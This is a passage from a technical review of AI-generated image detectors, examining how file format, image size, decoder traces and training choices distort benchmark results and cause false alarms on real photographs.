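GenImage pairs photographs from ImageNet with images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEGs of many sizes, mostly saved at quality 96. The generated images are PNGs, a lossless format, and each generator's images have one fixed size, between 128×128 and 1024×1024 pixels. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists five other datasets in which the real images were JPEG-compressed and the generated ones were not. A detector trained on such data can do well by treating JPEG compression as a sign that an image is real.

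Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on GenImage and then JPEG-compressed the generated test images. Even at quality 95, the networks classified many more of them as real. Compression both adds JPEG marks and damages the generator's traces, and either effect could explain the result.

A control using only real images separates the two better. Grommelt and colleagues gave uncompressed FFHQ portraits to the network trained on Midjourney images. These portraits contain no generator traces that compression could destroy.

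| Version of the real portraits | Correctly accepted as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG 70 | 99.99% |
| JPEG 60 | 100.0% |

The more the researchers compressed the photographs, the more often the network classified them as real. This is strong evidence that the network had learned to associate compression with photographs. But the control is imperfect because earlier processing had already interpolated the FFHQ portraits. The network may have mistaken some of the PNG versions for generated images because of interpolation traces, which JPEG compression then weakened.

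Grommelt and colleagues also retrained the networks on only photographs saved at quality 96 and generated images compressed to the same quality. The table gives the average accuracy over all combinations of training and test generators.

| Compression of the test images | Trained on original GenImage | Trained on equally compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| JPEG 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
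| JPEG 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

Removing the difference in file format improved accuracy at every quality, so the format had caused part of the failure. But it can't explain the whole loss, because accuracy at quality 60 was still only about 55 percent.

Image size can also reveal the label. ResNet-50 shrinks its input to 224×224 pixels, which halves a typical GenImage photograph of about 450 pixels but shrinks a 256-pixel image from GLIDE by an eighth. The network can learn to recognise how much an image has been shrunk. When Grommelt and colleagues tested photographs of different sizes, the networks made more mistakes on those close in size to the fakes they were trained on. The network trained on BigGAN, whose images are 128 pixels wide, correctly classified most photographs as real but did worse on very small ones.

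They then built training sets for generators that produce 512-pixel images, in which the real and generated images had similar sizes, the same JPEG quality and the same mix of subjects. This cut the number of training images from about 320,000 to 75,000, but average accuracy across generators still rose from 71.68 to 82.74 percent for ResNet-50 and from 74.09 to 85.83 percent for a transformer network. Accuracy fell in some cases where training and test fakes had the same size. For example, networks trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on Wukong, which suggests that their earlier accuracy had depended partly on the shared size.

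The 11-point gain doesn't measure the effect of size alone, because several properties changed at once. Random JPEG compression during training wouldn't fully remove the format difference. Grommelt and colleagues point out that photographs that were already JPEGs would then be compressed twice and generated images only once, and that double compression leaves different traces than single compression.

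File history can also distort tests of detectors that need no training on fakes. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) examined a method that passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and measures how much it changes, since generated images should change less. On GenImage files, one version of the method appeared to improve under compression. Its AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 at quality 50. When they first saved all images at quality 95, the increase fell from 0.022 to 0.011, and almost all of the remaining increase came from BigGAN images.

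Resizing had a much larger effect on this method. In another version, the AUC for BigGAN rose from 0.528 to 0.911 when Zhou and Wang resized all images from their original size to 512 pixels, while the AUC for Midjourney fell from 0.989 to 0.834. Resizing shrinks Midjourney's images by half but enlarges BigGAN's small images fourfold. The enlargement makes BigGAN's images smooth and probably easy for the autoencoder to reproduce. The high score for BigGAN may therefore be due more to the size of its images than to how it generates them.

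Similar doubts apply to results on newer generators. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on GPT-Image-2 images that contain text, such as posters and screenshots. NPR performed best, and JPEG compression harmed it more than the other alterations did. But the generated images were PNGs and some of the real ones were JPEGs, so compression may have harmed NPR either by destroying a generator trace or by removing a difference in file format that NPR had been using.

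Some researchers now choose test data that rules out the second explanation. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses Synthbuster, in which all real and generated images are uncompressed, and a version of GenImage in which the generated images were compressed at about the same quality as the real ones. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate results for compressed and uncompressed real images, so readers can see whether a detector's score depends on the format of the real images.

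## Can training make a detector rely less on fragile traces?

A detector can learn any difference between the real and fake images in its training data, including differences unrelated to image generation. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the training data, the form in which the network receives each image, or the network itself.

### Photographs and their reconstructions

The training of Corvi2023 shows how a misleading difference between real and fake images can arise. All its fakes were 256×256 pixels, while many of its photographs were larger. Training took a random crop from each image and resized it to 256×256. This often shrank crops from photographs but never crops from fakes, so the detector could treat signs of shrinking as evidence that an image was real.

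Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, removed this difference by making every fake from a photograph. They passed each photograph $x$ through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, without any denoising:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)).$$

The reconstruction has the same subject, size and proportions as the photograph, but it also has the decoder trace. Rajan and colleagues made 179,257 such pairs and used them to train the same kind of network as Corvi2023. In one version, each photograph and its reconstruction appeared in the same training batch with identical crops.

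They then resized 500 photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion images to between a quarter of their original width and twice that width. Corvi2023's scores for the fakes dropped with only slight shrinking, and its scores for the photographs rose with enlargement. The detectors trained on aligned data gave much steadier scores and did poorly only on very small copies. On processed images from Playground, another latent diffusion model, Corvi2023 detected 24 percent of the fakes and the version with paired batches detected 76 percent. Both classified more than 98 percent of the real images as real.

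But a reconstruction doesn't keep every property of the photograph. Some of the photographs had been compressed with WebP, and their reconstructions may lack the marks this leaves. The detector still associated these marks with real images, so its scores for Stable Diffusion images fell sharply when the researchers compressed those images with WebP. The detector also did badly on FLUX.1, whose autoencoder stores more numbers at each grid position. The better version of the detector caught only 25.9 percent of 1,950 FLUX.1 images.

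### Regenerated copies and partial edits

Guillaro and colleagues introduced B-Free in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. They gave 51,517 photographs to Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model with an empty mask, and the model regenerated each picture through its diffusion steps without changing the scene. The copies differed from the photographs even at the lowest frequencies, so a detector could learn from more than fine detail.

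They also had the model replace an object in each picture, and in some copies they restored the original background around the new object. The table shows average results over ten test sets, which include images from recent generators and from social networks.

| Fakes used for training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from text to match the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder reconstructions | 0.946 | 80.7% |
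| Regenerated copies | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Regenerated copies and replaced objects of the same kind | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| As above, with objects of other kinds and more image alterations | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Replacing the text-based fakes with reconstructions raised accuracy by 19 points but barely changed the AUC. Most of the gain therefore came from more scores falling on the correct side of the threshold, not from better ranking of the images. With reconstructions, accuracy on DALL·E 2, whose pixels come from a U-Net, was still only 52.2 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for the full method.

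The diffusion steps alone added less than a point, while the partial edits added much more. Most detectors failed on the exchanged images. B-Free recognised more of them than the other systems did, probably because it was trained on edits with a restored background, which resemble the exchanged images.

Guillaro and colleagues also collected 1,400 copies of real and fake images that had gone viral. B-Free's accuracy stayed at about 92 percent even on copies posted many days after the original, while most of the other detectors fell below 70 percent after a day. But all the fake images used to train B-Free came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and its developers expect it to fail on a generator that works completely differently.

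### Matching the frequencies

Reconstruction can introduce its own misleading difference between real and fake images. Photographs have often lost fine detail to JPEG compression, and an autoencoder may add detail at the same frequencies. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, warn that a detector may then treat rich fine detail as a sign of a fake, although the difference comes partly from the photograph's compression.

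Chen and colleagues tested this with SAFE, a detector from Li and colleagues' *Improving Synthetic Image Detection Towards Generalization*. SAFE flagged 93 percent of the reconstructions, but deleting the highest frequencies made it flag far fewer. The drop shows that SAFE used those frequencies, but not that the evidence there was misleading, because the deletion also removed part of the decoder trace.

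Their method, DDA, starts with a reconstruction and computes its cosine transform. It then replaces every coefficient above a chosen horizontal or vertical frequency with the photograph's own coefficient. Finally, it blends the result with the photograph:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = r\,x_{\text{real}} + (1-r)\,x_{\text{fake}}.$$

The method draws $r$ at random for each image. At $r = 0.4$, for example, the trace keeps 60 percent of its original amplitude, so the detector has to learn to recognise weak traces.

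The best threshold in their tests was 0.5. If this means half of the frequency range, the cut is at 1/4 cycle per pixel, and three quarters of the coefficients come from the photograph. The copies from the decoder's last doubling lie above the cut, so the detector can't learn them. It would have to use lower-frequency patterns, such as the peak at 1/8 cycle per pixel, which also survive JPEG compression better.

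### What alignment leaves to learn

Aligned data gives a detector little reason to learn subject matter or image size, or file format if the real and fake images share one. The main remaining difference is the decoder trace, so a detector trained on such data can depend on it even more than one trained on ordinary fakes.

Rajan and colleagues trained a version of their detector on 100,000 abstract pictures, drawn by short graphics programs, and on reconstructions of those pictures. The network had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs, but its training as a detector included no photographs. It still caught at least 98 percent of the unaltered fakes from each of six sources of latent diffusion images. However, it also wrongly flagged 15 percent of real photographs as fake, even though the researchers had adjusted its threshold.

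Chen and colleagues' results on GenImage show how well detectors work when the decoder trace is absent. They compressed the generated images at JPEG quality 96 to match the photographs. The table shows balanced accuracy for three detectors trained on reconstructions. The first uses ResNet-50, and the other two use DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images.

| Test generator | Rajan and colleagues | DINOv2, reconstructions only | DINOv2 with DDA |
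|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.7% | 91.0% | 97.3% |
| Midjourney | 97.5% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| ADM | 52.4% | 82.7% | 94.3% |
| GLIDE | 57.6% | 74.7% | 93.1% |
| BigGAN | 50.6% | 89.4% | 95.8% |
| Mean of 8 generators | 79.0% | 86.2% | 95.5% |

Rajan and colleagues' detector was nearly perfect on Stable Diffusion and Midjourney but close to chance on BigGAN and ADM, which have no latent decoder. The DINOv2 detector did far better on these two, although it had also trained only on reconstructions. DINOv2's pretraining probably helped, but the two detectors also used different autoencoders and amounts of data. Matching the frequencies then improved every result.

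Chen and colleagues conclude that their detector, DDA, has learned "a universal upsampling artifact", but their own test on reconstructions doesn't fully support this. DDA caught at least 98 percent of the images reconstructed by four autoencoders but only 73.9 percent of those reconstructed by Stable Diffusion 3.5's autoencoder. It also missed most inpainted images once Nebioglu and colleagues had restored the original background, which shows how much it depends on the decoder.

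DDA's developers also report that it does worse on heavily processed pictures and can misclassify smartphone photographs as synthetic, probably because phones now use AI to enhance them.

One remedy is to train on more than one kind of trace. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, made a second set of aligned fakes by shrinking photographs to a quarter of their width and restoring them with SRGAN, a GAN that enlarges pictures. A detector trained on autoencoder reconstructions did better on diffusion images, while one trained on SRGAN's outputs did better on GAN images. A single detector trained on both sets didn't reliably combine their strengths.

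They attribute this to a conflict between the two training signals. To measure it, they calculated the cosine similarity between the changes each set of fakes would make to the network's weights. This is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The average over 50 batches was 0.015, with 14 values below zero. The two signals were therefore nearly unrelated, which supports their explanation less strongly than a consistent conflict would.

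Their solution is to train one network on each set, freeze both, and train a small third network to combine them. The table shows average balanced accuracy on nine GANs and nine diffusion models.

| Method and underlying network | GANs | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| DDA, DINOv2 | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Two networks combined, DINOv2 | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| DDA, DINOv3 | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Two networks combined, DINOv3 | 94.1% | 95.1% |

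The second kind of fake helped with both versions of DINO. But replacing DINOv2 with its successor improved DDA's results on GANs almost as much as adding the second network did. Someone comparing methods built on different networks can therefore mistakenly credit the training data with an improvement that came from the network.

### Preserving or suppressing fine detail

SAFE crops images instead of resizing them to preserve the trace. During training, it also varies the images' colours, rotates them and hides random areas. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* compares cropping with resizing in six detectors. Cropping generally gave better results, mainly because the detectors recognised more real images as real. Its effect on the detection of generated images was small or inconsistent.

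A single crop also leaves out the rest of the image, which matters if only part of the image is generated. B-Free averages its scores over several crops of a large image. The detector in *No Pixel Left Behind* divides the whole image into tiles at their original resolution and combines them with a view of the full scene.

Patch shuffling cuts an image into squares and rearranges them, which preserves fine detail but breaks up recognisable objects. *SFLD* (2025) trains a separate classifier for each of several patch sizes and combines the scores of ten shuffled versions for each size.

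Patches need to be small enough to make objects unrecognisable but large enough to preserve the traces. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) reports the best accuracy at 16 pixels for one version of CLIP and at 14 for another. Rearranging 16-pixel patches keeps a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels aligned across the image, but rearranging 14-pixel patches doesn't. Since both sizes worked well, these detectors probably don't need a periodic pattern to stay aligned across the whole image.

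Frequency masking instead deletes random frequencies from each training image, which can remove part of the trace. A detector that depends on one frequency fails when that frequency is deleted, which would happen in 15 percent of the fakes at a masking rate of 15 percent. If the deletions were independent, a detector that could use any one of three frequencies would lose all three in only 0.3 percent of the fakes.

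*Frequency Masking for Universal Deepfake Detection* (2024) introduced this method for detecting fakes from many generators. A follow-up, *Towards Sustainable Universal Deepfake Detection with Frequency-Domain Masking* (2025), found that a masking rate of 15 percent worked best and that masking across all bands gave the best average result. The best band to mask still depended on the type of fake. Masking middle frequencies worked best on face swaps, while masking high frequencies worked best on models that enlarge or brighten photographs.

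These methods differ partly because researchers disagree about which evidence is misleading. *BIAS-ID* (2026) argues that detectors should focus on low-level traces that people can't see, because generated images often look real. By contrast, *FAIR* describes networks that memorise high-frequency noise and spectral anomalies while ignoring the overall scene. Preserving fine detail makes sense for unprocessed images from a familiar type of decoder. Suppressing the strongest frequencies makes more sense if the generator is new or a website has resized the image, but otherwise it discards useful evidence.

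### Learning the spectrum of real images

A detector could avoid learning any particular generator's traces by learning what real images look like. *Any Resolution AI Generated Image Detection by Spectral Learning* (Karageorgiou et al., 2025) presents SPAI, a detector based on this idea. The researchers hide some of the frequencies in real images and train a network to restore them. The network should restore frequencies less accurately in generated images, where they are related differently.

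SPAI classifies an image by comparing the network's internal descriptions of the original with those of versions containing only its low or high frequencies (*FiSeR*, 2026). It does this for small patches at their original resolution and combines the results, so it doesn't have to resize large images. Karageorgiou and colleagues report an AUC 5.5 points above the best earlier method, averaged over 13 generators.

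The method assumes that real images have a stable spectral pattern, but compression, resizing and phone software all change a photograph's spectrum. In Nebioglu and colleagues' experiment, SPAI wrongly flagged about 42 percent of the real photographs.

### Ignoring evidence that an image is real

Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, take the opposite approach. They argue that a detector should look only for a generator's traces, and treat an image as real if it finds none. Their method changes only the last layer of a trained detector, which computes

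$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i + b\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a score between 0 and 1. The features $h_i$ come from a ReLU, so they are never negative, and each can only push the score toward "fake" if its weight is positive or toward "real" if its weight is negative. Rajan and Lee retrain only these weights, setting any that become negative to zero.

A simplified detector with two features shows why this can help. It assigns a weight of 4 to $h_1$, the strength of a decoder trace, and a weight of −3 to $h_2$, the amount of crisp detail.

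| Image | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum with both features | Sum with $h_1$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Older generator | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Newer generator | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

With a threshold of zero, the crisp detail makes the detector miss the newer generator's image. If the detector doesn't use that feature, a threshold of 1 separates both fakes from the photograph.

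Rajan and Lee found this pattern in Corvi2023. They reconstructed 3,000 photographs with both FLUX.1's autoencoder and the older one used to make Corvi2023's training fakes. The FLUX.1 versions had weaker fake features and often stronger real ones, although both sets showed the same scenes. Retraining the last layer raised average precision on unprocessed FLUX.1 images from 57.3 to 99.3 for Corvi2023 and from 80.6 to 90.5 for Rajan and colleagues' aligned detector. The original Corvi2023 had therefore already extracted evidence that could identify most FLUX.1 images, but other features outweighed it.

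The change also raised Corvi2023's average precision from 6.1 to 97.5 on images with about half their pixels inpainted. Random scoring would give about 5, because the test had 300 fakes and 6,000 real images. Average precision doesn't measure how many fakes the detector would catch at a fixed threshold.

Enlarging real photographs still made the retrained detector score them as more fake, because the network had learned to treat signs of enlargement as a fake feature. A positive weight can also raise the fake score when a real feature is missing. For example, if $c$ is the strength of a compression mark, the network can compute the feature $\max(0, 1-c)$, which is large when the mark is absent. Rajan and Lee suspect this is why the network classified photographs less accurately when they trained all of it with only positive weights.

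### Combining several kinds of evidence

Many newer detectors use more than one cue, so they may still work when one of them disappears. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) combines semantic, frequency, statistical and spatial features, and Li and colleagues' tail-uplift detector adds spectral guidance during training.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Frequency-aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection* that such combinations can still suffer from "frequency shortcut bias", in which the network relies on the frequencies that most easily identify its training generator. Their detector, FGINet, divides an image into an average and three sets of differences between neighbouring pixels. It discards the average because DINOv3 separately analyses the whole picture. During training, it hides each 8×8 patch of each set with 40 percent probability.

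Masking slightly lowered accuracy on familiar generators but raised it on new ones, which supports the diagnosis. But the gain was small. On Chameleon, a set of realistic images from social media, masked frequency features raised accuracy from 81.8 to 83.1 percent. A different way of feeding frequency information into DINOv3 raised it to 88.8 percent without masking. The complete system, which also pushes real and fake images further apart in the network's feature space, reached 92.5 percent.

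FGINet resizes images and crops them to 224×224 pixels before testing them, so its results on much larger originals can't show that the finest upsampling traces survived.

### Scores on shared benchmarks

Accuracy depends heavily on how researchers prepare the test files. Zhou and colleagues list SAFE's accuracy as 95.5 percent on the original GenImage. Chen and colleagues, who compressed the generated images to match the photographs, measured 50.3 percent for SAFE. The two results may come from differently trained versions of SAFE, but the gap is too large to treat the tests as equivalent. FGINet's 96.7 percent on the original files therefore can't be compared with DDA's 95.5 percent on the compressed ones.

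The next table uses three benchmarks that appear in both papers. Synthbuster contains uncompressed images, while WildRF and Chameleon contain images from the internet. The FGINet scores come from Zhou and colleagues, and the others come from the 2026 study by Li, Yang and colleagues. Both papers list the same scores for the original DDA on Synthbuster and WildRF, so the tests are probably comparable on those two benchmarks.

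| Detector | Synthbuster | WildRF | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 46.5% | 54.2% | 59.2% |
| Rajan and colleagues | 77.4% | 80.1% | 71.0% |
| DDA, DINOv2 | 90.1% | 90.3% | 82.4% |
| DDA, DINOv3 | 90.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Two networks combined, DINOv3 | 92.9% | 95.6% | 87.9% |
| FGINet, DINOv3 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 92.5% |

The large differences show that preserving fine detail did little for SAFE on these images and that matching the frequencies did better than simple reconstruction. The differences among the three DINOv3 detectors are too small and inconsistent to rank them. Chen and colleagues' own scores for DDA were 94.6, 95.1 and 74.3 percent, each 4 to 8 points above or below the retest.

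In the earlier comparison with CuRe, DDA also did worse, especially under strong compression, on AIGIBench, which its developers hadn't used. Rajan and colleagues tested their detector only on images from latent diffusion models and Midjourney, where it works best, so the later tests on GANs and pixel-space models were much harder for it.

### Relying on subject matter instead

A detector that can't use low-level traces may rely on what a picture shows. If most of the training fakes are portraits and most of the real images are landscapes, it could learn to treat faces as evidence of generation. This shortcut would still work after resizing and compression but would fail when the subjects change.

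*When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports that detectors built on large pretrained networks still organise images by subject after training, and do so more strongly on unfamiliar data. It calls this "semantic fallback". Images whose features mainly reflected the subject were more likely to be misclassified, though such images may simply be harder to classify. Weakening the subject-related part of the features improved detection on unfamiliar data, which is better evidence that subject matter interferes with detection.

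Guillaro and colleagues found a similar instability in three detectors based on CLIP. A detector's scores for the same generator could shift from mostly fake to mostly real when the researchers switched to a different source of photographs and to fakes modelled on those photographs. The sources differed in both subjects and file processing, so either could explain the shift. In a separate test, training only a final layer on top of DINOv2's fixed features gave 68.5 percent accuracy, while training the whole network on the same aligned data gave 95.2 percent. They suggest that the fixed features mostly describe the scene, which is the same in both images of an aligned pair.

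Aligned data largely prevents this failure, because the subject no longer predicts the label. Other methods try to remove subject information from the features. *NS-Net* (2025) does this with CLIP's features and feeds the network selected patches instead of a resized picture. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) trains a detector adversarially so that its features don't depend too closely on one generator's patterns or on particular subjects.

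The content of a picture can also be real evidence that it was generated. *When Eyes Betray AI* (2026) proposes gaze as an additional cue and checks whether the people in a picture look in plausible directions. It reports that five detectors based mainly on low-level evidence averaged only 43 to 60 percent balanced accuracy on its three main benchmarks. An implausible gaze would remain visible after moderate resizing or compression. But the cue works only in pictures of people, and a generator that draws eyes correctly would remove it.

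## Is an upsampling trace a shortcut, and what follows for safety classifiers?

Upsampling traces often fit Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, since resizing an image or changing a generator's last layer can defeat a detector that relies on them. But investigators treat fingerprints as evidence even though a smudged one is useless, so whether the trace is a shortcut also depends on what the detector's output is supposed to mean.

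### The case for legitimate evidence

The metal token in the X-ray example correlated with pneumonia only because of how the hospitals had collected their scans. An upsampling trace is more closely connected to its label, because the generator causes the trace. A decoder tends to leave the same peaks regardless of what the picture shows or who collected the data.

Image forensics has also long used marks that people can't see. Investigators link photographs to a camera by the noise fingerprint of its sensor, and *Advanced Synthetic Image Detection Using Hybrid Feature Extraction* (2026) treats the absence of such a fingerprint as a sign that an image was generated.

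A decoder trace can be just as specific. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measures how little an image $v$ changes in an autoencoder, as in the method that Zhou and Wang examined. The change should be smallest for images that the same decoder produced. The network DINOv3 turns the image and its copy $R(v)$ into lists of numbers $\phi(v)$ and $\phi(R(v))$, and the score is

$$s(v) = -\log\big(1-\cos(\phi(v),\phi(R(v)))\big).$$

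The cosine approaches 1 as the two lists become more alike, so a high score means little changed. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of photographs, the exact decoders of four Stable Diffusion models caught 94 to 100 percent of those models' images. Nearly identical versions of the decoders caught only 7 to 42 percent. For one of the four models, SDXL, Pandey identified the matching version only after seeing the results. A match is therefore strong evidence of which decoder produced the pixels.

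A detector can use different evidence than people do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that some patterns people don't notice predict an image's label, and that classifiers use them for that reason. They altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to a different class, then trained a new network on the altered images with those seemingly wrong classes as labels. The new network still classified many ordinary test images correctly, so the unnoticed patterns must have been informative.

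They also defined what makes such patterns fragile. Let $y$ be +1 for a generated image and −1 for a real one, and let $f(x)$ be the strength of a feature relative to its average. The feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is also positive, where $\delta$ covers all the changes that someone might make to the image. A faint checkerboard is useful on untouched files but not robust if the changes include JPEG compression at quality 75. Ilyas and colleagues studied tiny changes designed to mislead a network, whereas websites remove upsampling traces without trying to.

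### The case for a shortcut

The trace's fragility makes it weak evidence, but a more basic problem is that it shows how software processed the pixels, while people who consult a detector usually want to know whether somebody invented the scene. A decoder leaves its trace whether its input came from a text prompt or a photograph, which is why Corvi2023 flagged 91 percent of photographs that had only been through an autoencoder. Developers can also remove part of the trace by changing the last upsampling step, without making the pictures any more real.

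*LAION-Mobile* (Von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) defines the label by content. It counts an image as real if a camera captured a physical scene, regardless of the phone's processing, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised the content. Under this definition, a detector that flags a photograph as fake because of its processing has made a mistake.

Many researchers have used a different definition, often without stating it. ForenSynths labels photographs as fake if a network has enlarged or brightened them. A detector trained on aligned data is following its training labels when it flags a reconstructed photograph. The upsampling trace is a shortcut only if someone interprets the detector's verdict as a statement about the scene.

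### Real photographs that a neural network has processed

The two definitions give different answers for a photograph saved with JPEG AI, which became an international standard in February 2025. It uses an encoder and a decoder network, much like an autoencoder. The standard fixes the decoder, so files from different manufacturers should contain similar traces. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, found that the average noise residuals of JPEG AI images have spectral peaks like those of generated images, though weaker.

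They tested nine detector versions, each on its original test data. The table shows how often five of them flagged real photographs. The JPEG AI columns give the file size in bits per pixel. At 0.25 bits, a 1,024×1,024-pixel photograph takes up about 33 kilobytes.

| Detector | Original files | JPEG AI, 1.0 | JPEG AI, 0.5 | JPEG AI, 0.25 | JPEG AI, 0.12 | Ordinary JPEG, quality 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
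| NPR | 13% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Gragnaniello and colleagues | 3% | 8% | 38% | 86% | 96% | 0% |
| Corvi2023 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 52% | 97% | 11% |
| UnivFD | 2% | 4% | 8% | 19% | 42% | 3% |
| Wang and colleagues, version B | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 16% | 0% |

All nine detectors flagged more photographs as generated at the strongest compression, between 16 and 99 percent of them. Ordinary JPEG compression mostly made the detectors miss generated images instead. NPR's verdict depended almost completely on the file format. It missed 2 percent of generated images in their original format but essentially all of them at JPEG quality 65.

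Smoothing may explain some of the false alarms, because strong compression also removes fine detail. Cannas and colleagues argue that smoothing can't explain all of them, since standard quality measures remained high, but they didn't test equally blurred photographs. Pandey found that detectors trained on autoencoder copies flagged 13 to 40 percent of blurred photographs unless the training data also included blurred real images.

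Cannas and colleagues retrained one detector after applying JPEG AI to a fifth of its training images, and its false positive rate fell from 78 to 41 percent at 0.25 bits per pixel and from 96 to 65 percent at 0.12. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) proposes statistical cues for distinguishing JPEG AI images from generated ones, so the two kinds of decoder trace may be separable.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many photographs arrive as JPEG AI files. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 images are generated, and Corvi2023 catches 54 percent of them, as it did on original files. With almost no false alarms, nearly all of its 540 or so flags are correct. If a tenth of the 9,000 photographs instead arrive as JPEG AI files at 0.25 bits per pixel, the detector wrongly flags about 470 of those 900, and only a little over half of its flags are correct.

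The evidence on phone cameras is harder to interpret because the results depend on which images are used to set the detectors' thresholds. Von Stryk and Keuper ran 12 detectors on smartphone photographs from the web, testing most of them on 9,115 photographs. They set each threshold where the false positive rate equals the miss rate on a separate set of real and generated images. With thresholds from older GAN images, several detectors flagged at most 11 percent of the phone photographs as generated. The same detectors flagged 17 to 91 percent with thresholds from a 2026 benchmark of modern images.

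Much of this increase follows from how they set the threshold. The best AUC on the modern benchmark was 0.624. If the scores of real and generated images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC, set so that its two error rates are equal, would wrongly flag about 41 percent of the benchmark's own real photographs. UnivFD flagged 39.1 percent of the phone photographs, which is no worse. The highest rates suggest an additional problem with phone photographs, but neural enhancement is an unlikely cause for most of them. Only 10.9 percent of the full collection came from phones that rely heavily on such enhancement, and 212 of its 935,399 images came from phones released in 2021 or later.

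The position paper *Deepfakes* (2025) tested detectors on photos from newer phones, and most did much worse on RAW files from the iPhone 13 and 15 Pro. On downsized and compressed iPhone photos from the web, most did as well as on their usual test data. The RAW files' size and lack of compression may explain the drop better than neural enhancement does, because RAW files usually skip much of a phone's processing.

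Some phone cameras also make it hard to separate processing from invention. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes digital zoom that can invent the characters on a number plate the lens couldn't resolve, or subtly change a face. Such a picture records a physical scene, but a generative model has synthesised part of it, so the definition based on content doesn't classify it clearly either.

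In the old ForenSynths benchmark, Wang and colleagues' detector was scored as correct when it recognised photographs enlarged by a neural network, but someone asking whether the scene was real would call the same verdicts false alarms. Mareen and colleagues found that a newer enlarging network, Real-ESRGAN, badly disrupted tools that locate edits in partly edited photographs. That result doesn't show how often a detector would flag an enlarged but unedited photograph.

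Even ordinary resizing can cause a false alarm. *Look Closer* (2026) shows two photographs whose scores rose above the 0.5 threshold when the researchers resized them to 256×256 pixels, one from 0.10 to 0.58 and the other from 0.41 to 0.92. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Commercial tools make similar mistakes, though their developers rarely disclose what evidence the tools use. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), written for the media-monitoring company NewsGuard, tested five tools on 15 genuine news photographs. One tool flagged six as AI-generated, another flagged three and a third flagged one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. With only 15 photographs, a tool that flagged none could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 18 percent.

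They then asked chatbots to improve the lighting in each photograph and blur unnecessary parts of the background. The tools flagged between 27 and 93 percent of the results. A founder of ScamAI, the tool with the highest rate, said even minor enhancements leave a trace of AI editing and that the tool classifies such images as manipulated. ScamAI's label can therefore apply to a real photograph that was only edited with AI, and a reader who sees "AI-generated" may wrongly conclude that the event never happened.

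### Which labels the trace supports

A clear upsampling trace supports labeling pixels as the output of a neural decoder, provided that ordinary JPEG compression or resizing can't explain the trace. If the exact decoder is available, the trace can also support naming it. Labeling the picture as the work of an image generator requires the further assumption that few genuine photographs in the same stream have passed through a similar network. That assumption was reasonable in 2019, but it becomes less so as neural compression and enhancement spread.

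An upsampling trace doesn't justify labeling a scene as invented or a picture as misleading. Cannas and colleagues note that if neural networks process all media, forensic analysts will have to determine whether the processing was harmful, and the trace can't show that.

We can conclude even less from the absence of a trace. A website may have removed the trace, the generator may use an unfamiliar decoder, or an editor may have pasted generated content into an untouched photograph. In these cases, a detector could report "no decoder trace found", but it would not have enough evidence to report "real".

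### People can't check the verdicts

A safety classifier helps decide what to block, remove or investigate. If its evidence is visible, human reviewers can check a sample of its verdicts. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Das, Epoch AI) reports that US adults identified about 71 percent of images from early Midjourney models but only 54 percent of images from models released since 2025. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) reports a success rate of 62 percent in about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people who played an online game run by Microsoft researchers.

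Reviewers who are right 54 percent of the time hardly help. Suppose a detector has accepted 1,000 images as real and 100 of them are fake. If the reviewers are equally accurate on real and fake images, they will flag 54 of the fakes and 414 of the real images. Only 11.5 percent of the images they flag will be fake, compared with 10 percent in a random sample of the accepted images. Taking a majority vote of five reviewers would raise accuracy only to about 57 percent, even if their errors were independent.

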